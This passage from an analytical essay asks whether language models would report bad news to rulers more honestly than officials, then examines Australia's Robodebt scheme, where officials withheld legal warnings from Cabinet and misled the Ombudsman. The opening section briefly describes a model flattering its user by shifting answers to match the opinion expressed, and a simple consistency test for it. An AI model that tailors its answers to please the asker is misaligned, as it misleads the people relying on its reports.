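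### An adviser with no career

There is also a good argument that a language model would report bad news more readily than an official would. Wuhan's doctors and officials kept quiet to protect their careers. A language model has no job to lose or family to worry about, and a ruler can't frighten it with prison. Harari himself makes this point. If the propaganda department in J. Prefecture had let a model forward complaints to the province, it wouldn't have held any back to protect former colleagues unless the staff had told it to.

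Unlike Putkaradze's advisers, a new model also has no earlier false reports to stay consistent with. If it reports 100 units of grain where its predecessor reported 133.1, nobody needs to attribute the drop to the new model's incompetence. But the officials who supplied the old figure would still have to explain the difference, and they might be the ones who decide whether to install the new model.

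Software has already found things that people didn't report, such as the rigged street-lighting tender in Jiangshan. Chinese language models also answer many sensitive questions. DeepSeek replied to about two thirds of the questions in Pan and Xu's study, although some of its replies were badly wrong. Many facts a ruler needs are much less sensitive than those questions. A minister who asks which counties have the most unpaid wages might get a straight answer if somebody has recorded the wages honestly.

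The people who develop and use a language model have careers to protect. Its developer can lose permission to operate, and the official who prints out its answer has to hand it to a superior. Their fear can shape the training data, the ratings and the choice of which answers to pass on, even though the model feels none.

A ruler who used the model himself could check for flattery with little effort. He could ask whether a campaign had succeeded, first as a supporter and then, in a new conversation, as someone who thinks it failed. If the answer changed with the opinion he expressed, he would know not to rely on it. A consistent answer could still be wrong, because the model might have learned the same official account he would have heard from everyone else.

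## Robodebt, where officials suppressed warnings in a democracy

A minister in a democracy can learn from newspapers, courts and opposition politicians what his own officials keep from him. Australia had all three when its government used a scheme known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The case can therefore help show which of the failures described above need an autocrat. Robodebt was a simple automated system that compared two sets of income figures and did some division, without any machine learning.

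The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. We know in unusual detail what they told each other and their ministers because a later government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of every chapter.

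### A debt made by division

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on her income in that fortnight. But employers reported income to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under the invented rules of this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each.

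| | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |
| Debt with a 10 per cent penalty | A$0 | A$5,720 |

The woman owes nothing. Her employer's figure and her own reports were both correct, but an annual total doesn't show when she earned the money, and better software couldn't have worked that out from the total. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is steady all year, but people who need benefits often have incomes that vary. Human Services had reason to expect mistakes, because its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to a summary by the Department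 of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

For years, staff had compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt's planners wanted to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, almost entirely online. The recipient now had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for a job she had left five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If she didn't reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, the software averaged it.

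The scheme treated silence as agreement. In a 2015 trial, about 60 per cent of people didn't respond. By late January 2017, the online system had produced debts based on averaged income for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

The results could then look like proof that the method worked. About 80 per cent of the letters that Human Services sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the error rate. The true error rate was probably higher, because many of the debts were calculated by averaging and could themselves be wrong. Similarly, a detention in Xinjiang could look like confirmation that the police platform had flagged the right person.

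### The warning that never reached the Cabinet paper

In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services warned that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Policy staff added that the amounts could be wrong. In January 2015 the department sent its objections to Human Services, which was drafting a brief for ministers. Mark Withnell, a senior manager there, removed any mention of averaging or a need for new legislation from the draft.

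The version that reached ministers in February mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation, but didn't make clear that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes to the law. Eleven days later the departments had a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. It left out averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

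The plan had hardly changed. It still covered 866,857 cases, and expected gross savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. In its overview, reprinted by Tasmanian Times, the Royal Commission therefore finds it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought the legal problem had gone away.

The promised savings help to explain why the Cabinet paper omitted the warning. The government had made cutting debt a priority, and in January Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The welfare package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through the new scheme. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier. That would have met strong opposition, so admitting the legal problem to Cabinet would have put most of the savings in doubt.

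In their estimate, officials also assumed that years with hundreds of thousands of mismatches must contain large unrecovered debts. But a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, which probably accounted for most of the money overpaid.

Investigators have disagreed about who misled whom. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet, that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the paper was misleading, and that Morrison let Cabinet be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at Social Services while the paper was being prepared, but it clears Campbell and Morrison of corruption. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry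 clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise their advice was misleading. On either account, the paper lacked a legal warning that officials in both departments had read. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture also kept unwelcome information from its superiors, but without writing anything false.

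Bad results might also not reach senior officials. After the 2015 trial, staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but according to an email that November, it would not be sent to her. The Royal Commission couldn't establish whether somebody had told her the results in person or whether her subordinates had been afraid to deliver bad news. One manager described such a fear in his evidence.

### Objections inside and outside the departments

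Some staff objected early. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations in 2014 about advancing the proposal without testing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the process couldn't find all the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Campbell, who in the Royal Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns. Other public servants told the inquiry they felt silenced, and some left their jobs. Officials who resisted in Xinjiang risked their freedom as well as their careers.

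The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. He relied on the two departments for documents, though he appeared to be an independent channel. Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and didn't mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a new opinion. She now wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" if a recipient had provided no information. She cited no statute or court decision, and the Royal Commission found that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

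In February the Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging, and the department sent only the new opinion. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, had decided to withhold the old one. But Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison had signed, which mentioned new legislation, so his staff asked again. This time the department sent both opinions and said Human Services had dealt with the original concern by letting people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the plan had included that step from the start.

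Officials misled the Ombudsman's inquiry into the scheme. Its report of April 2017 didn't question whether averaging was lawful, and it accepted that the debts were accurate given the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report to rebut criticism from journalists, academics and a Senate committee.

Recipients could also take their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn officials' decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. Human Services didn't appeal. It followed the tribunal's instructions in that case but kept using averaging on everybody else, and it treated similar rulings the same way. An appeal might have led to a public ruling on the whole scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients, and even other tribunal members, had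 no easy way to learn about them.

Officials also left unwelcome documents unfinished. In 2017 the consultancy PwC had almost completed a critical report when work on it stopped, and Human Services paid for it without receiving it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful. The department paid but never asked for a final version. That year Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful. By her account, the department's chief lawyer assured her that it was, although its lawyers had found only weak arguments for averaging in January 2017.

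### From the first headlines to the last debt

The online system went into full operation in September 2016, and by December newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The publicity led Human Services to pause the system in January 2017, and staff later had to take a manual step before the software could average anyone's income, but averaging continued. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, also used information about individual recipients in the media, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

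Lawsuits stopped the scheme. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Within weeks, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging her income could not prove she owed anything. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on important legal questions. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. The Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid soon afterwards.

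| Who found fault | When | What officials did | Time until averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at Social Services | Late 2014 | Left the warning out of the Cabinet paper | About 5 years |
| Journalists | December 2016 | Paused and modified the scheme | Almost 3 years |
| The tribunal | March 2017 | Corrected individual debts | 2 years 8 months |
| Clayton Utz | August 2018 | Left the opinion in draft | 15 months |
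| Masterton, in court | February 2019 | Cut her debt to zero | 9 months |
| The Solicitor-General | September 2019 | Told the minister five weeks later | 8 weeks |

The court cases differed from the earlier objections because the department could not keep a Federal Court judgment quiet or confine it to one person. Lawyers advising on the case had to predict what a judge would decide, whereas the lawyer who wrote the "last resort" opinion in 2017 had been under pressure to give her colleagues what they needed.

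The scheme had closed completely in June 2020, before the government changed, but the change of government helped establish what had happened. A Senate committee's final report, Parliament of Australia's *Accountability and justice* (2022), came out in May 2022. It includes a section on the government's deliberate withholding of information and calls for a royal commission. The opposition, which had promised one, won the election that month. The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023, more than eight years after Cabinet had approved the scheme.

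### The cost and who answered for it

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Australian Prime Minister's press statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. People described anxiety, shame and lasting distrust of the government. Several people who had received demands died by suicide, and the mothers of two young men gave evidence to the inquiry. Tudge knew by July 2017 that at least two families had named the scheme as a factor in a death, but he didn't order a full review.

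Robodebt also failed the government it was meant to serve. It was supposed to save A$4.772 billion up to 2021–22, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. If Parliament had made averaging lawful, the software might have served ministers better, but the woman in the example would still have received a demand for A$5,720.

In June 2020 Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme (APRA, 2024). That November the government settled a class action by the recipients. The New Daily (2023) values the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but only A$112 million was compensation, and the rest was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, after members of the class action returned to court with evidence from the Royal Commission.

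Holding officials to account took even longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people, including Morrison, Campbell, Withnell and Wilson, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in April 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the decision. The agency investigated from April 2025 to March 2026 and found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and by Wilson, who had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It didn't refer either of them for prosecution because key admissions they had made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

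The other four were cleared, and Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) presents the result as a rejection of the Royal Commission's case against him. In a separate process, investigators found in September 2024 that Leon had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, partly by misrepresenting legal advice. The Royal Commission had also criticised her for misleadingly assuring the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the scheme's legal position was not uncertain. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the investigations the Royal Commission recommended are now complete.

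### Correction without the government's consent

All this could suggest that democracies are weak at correcting their mistakes. The press described the main problem within months, yet the government went on raising unlawful debts for almost three more years. The Ombudsman's inquiry helped prolong the scheme. Recipients, many of them poor or ill, had to sue the state before it would stop, and refunds could not undo the deaths. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, says many victims will find it hard to reconcile the harm with the lack of criminal referrals. A critic quoted by The Point (2026) complains that senior officials still stonewall parliament and mishandle requests for information.

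The speed of correction is a poor way to distinguish Australia's political system from China's, because China has sometimes reversed a misuse of software much faster than Australia reversed Robodebt. In Zhengzhou, inspectors punished the officials behind the false red health codes within about a week of the first foreign reports.

China and Australia differ more clearly in who has to permit a correction. The inspectors in Zhengzhou answered to the party, which could limit how senior an official they investigated, and they named nobody above the officials who had given the order. In Australia, ministers wanted to keep the scheme, defended it in public and had the Ombudsman's report on their side. They still had to give it up, because Masterton and Amato could challenge it in a court that ministers didn't control. The next government could then open its predecessor's files and had a political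 interest in doing so. A detainee in Xinjiang had no comparable court, and outsiders know about her case largely through leaks.

Robodebt shows that officials can misreport to their superiors in a democracy too. They softened a warning and misled an investigator, though nobody would have gone to prison for telling the truth, apparently because they knew what their superiors wanted to hear. But one case can't show how reliably democracies correct such schemes, because it can't be compared with any that nobody exposed.

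Some of the delay was avoidable. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, requiring departments to finish draft legal opinions or record why they hadn't, and publishing important tribunal decisions on welfare. If such decisions had been published in March 2017, anyone with a debt based on income averaging could have cited Carney's ruling two and a half years before the government gave in.
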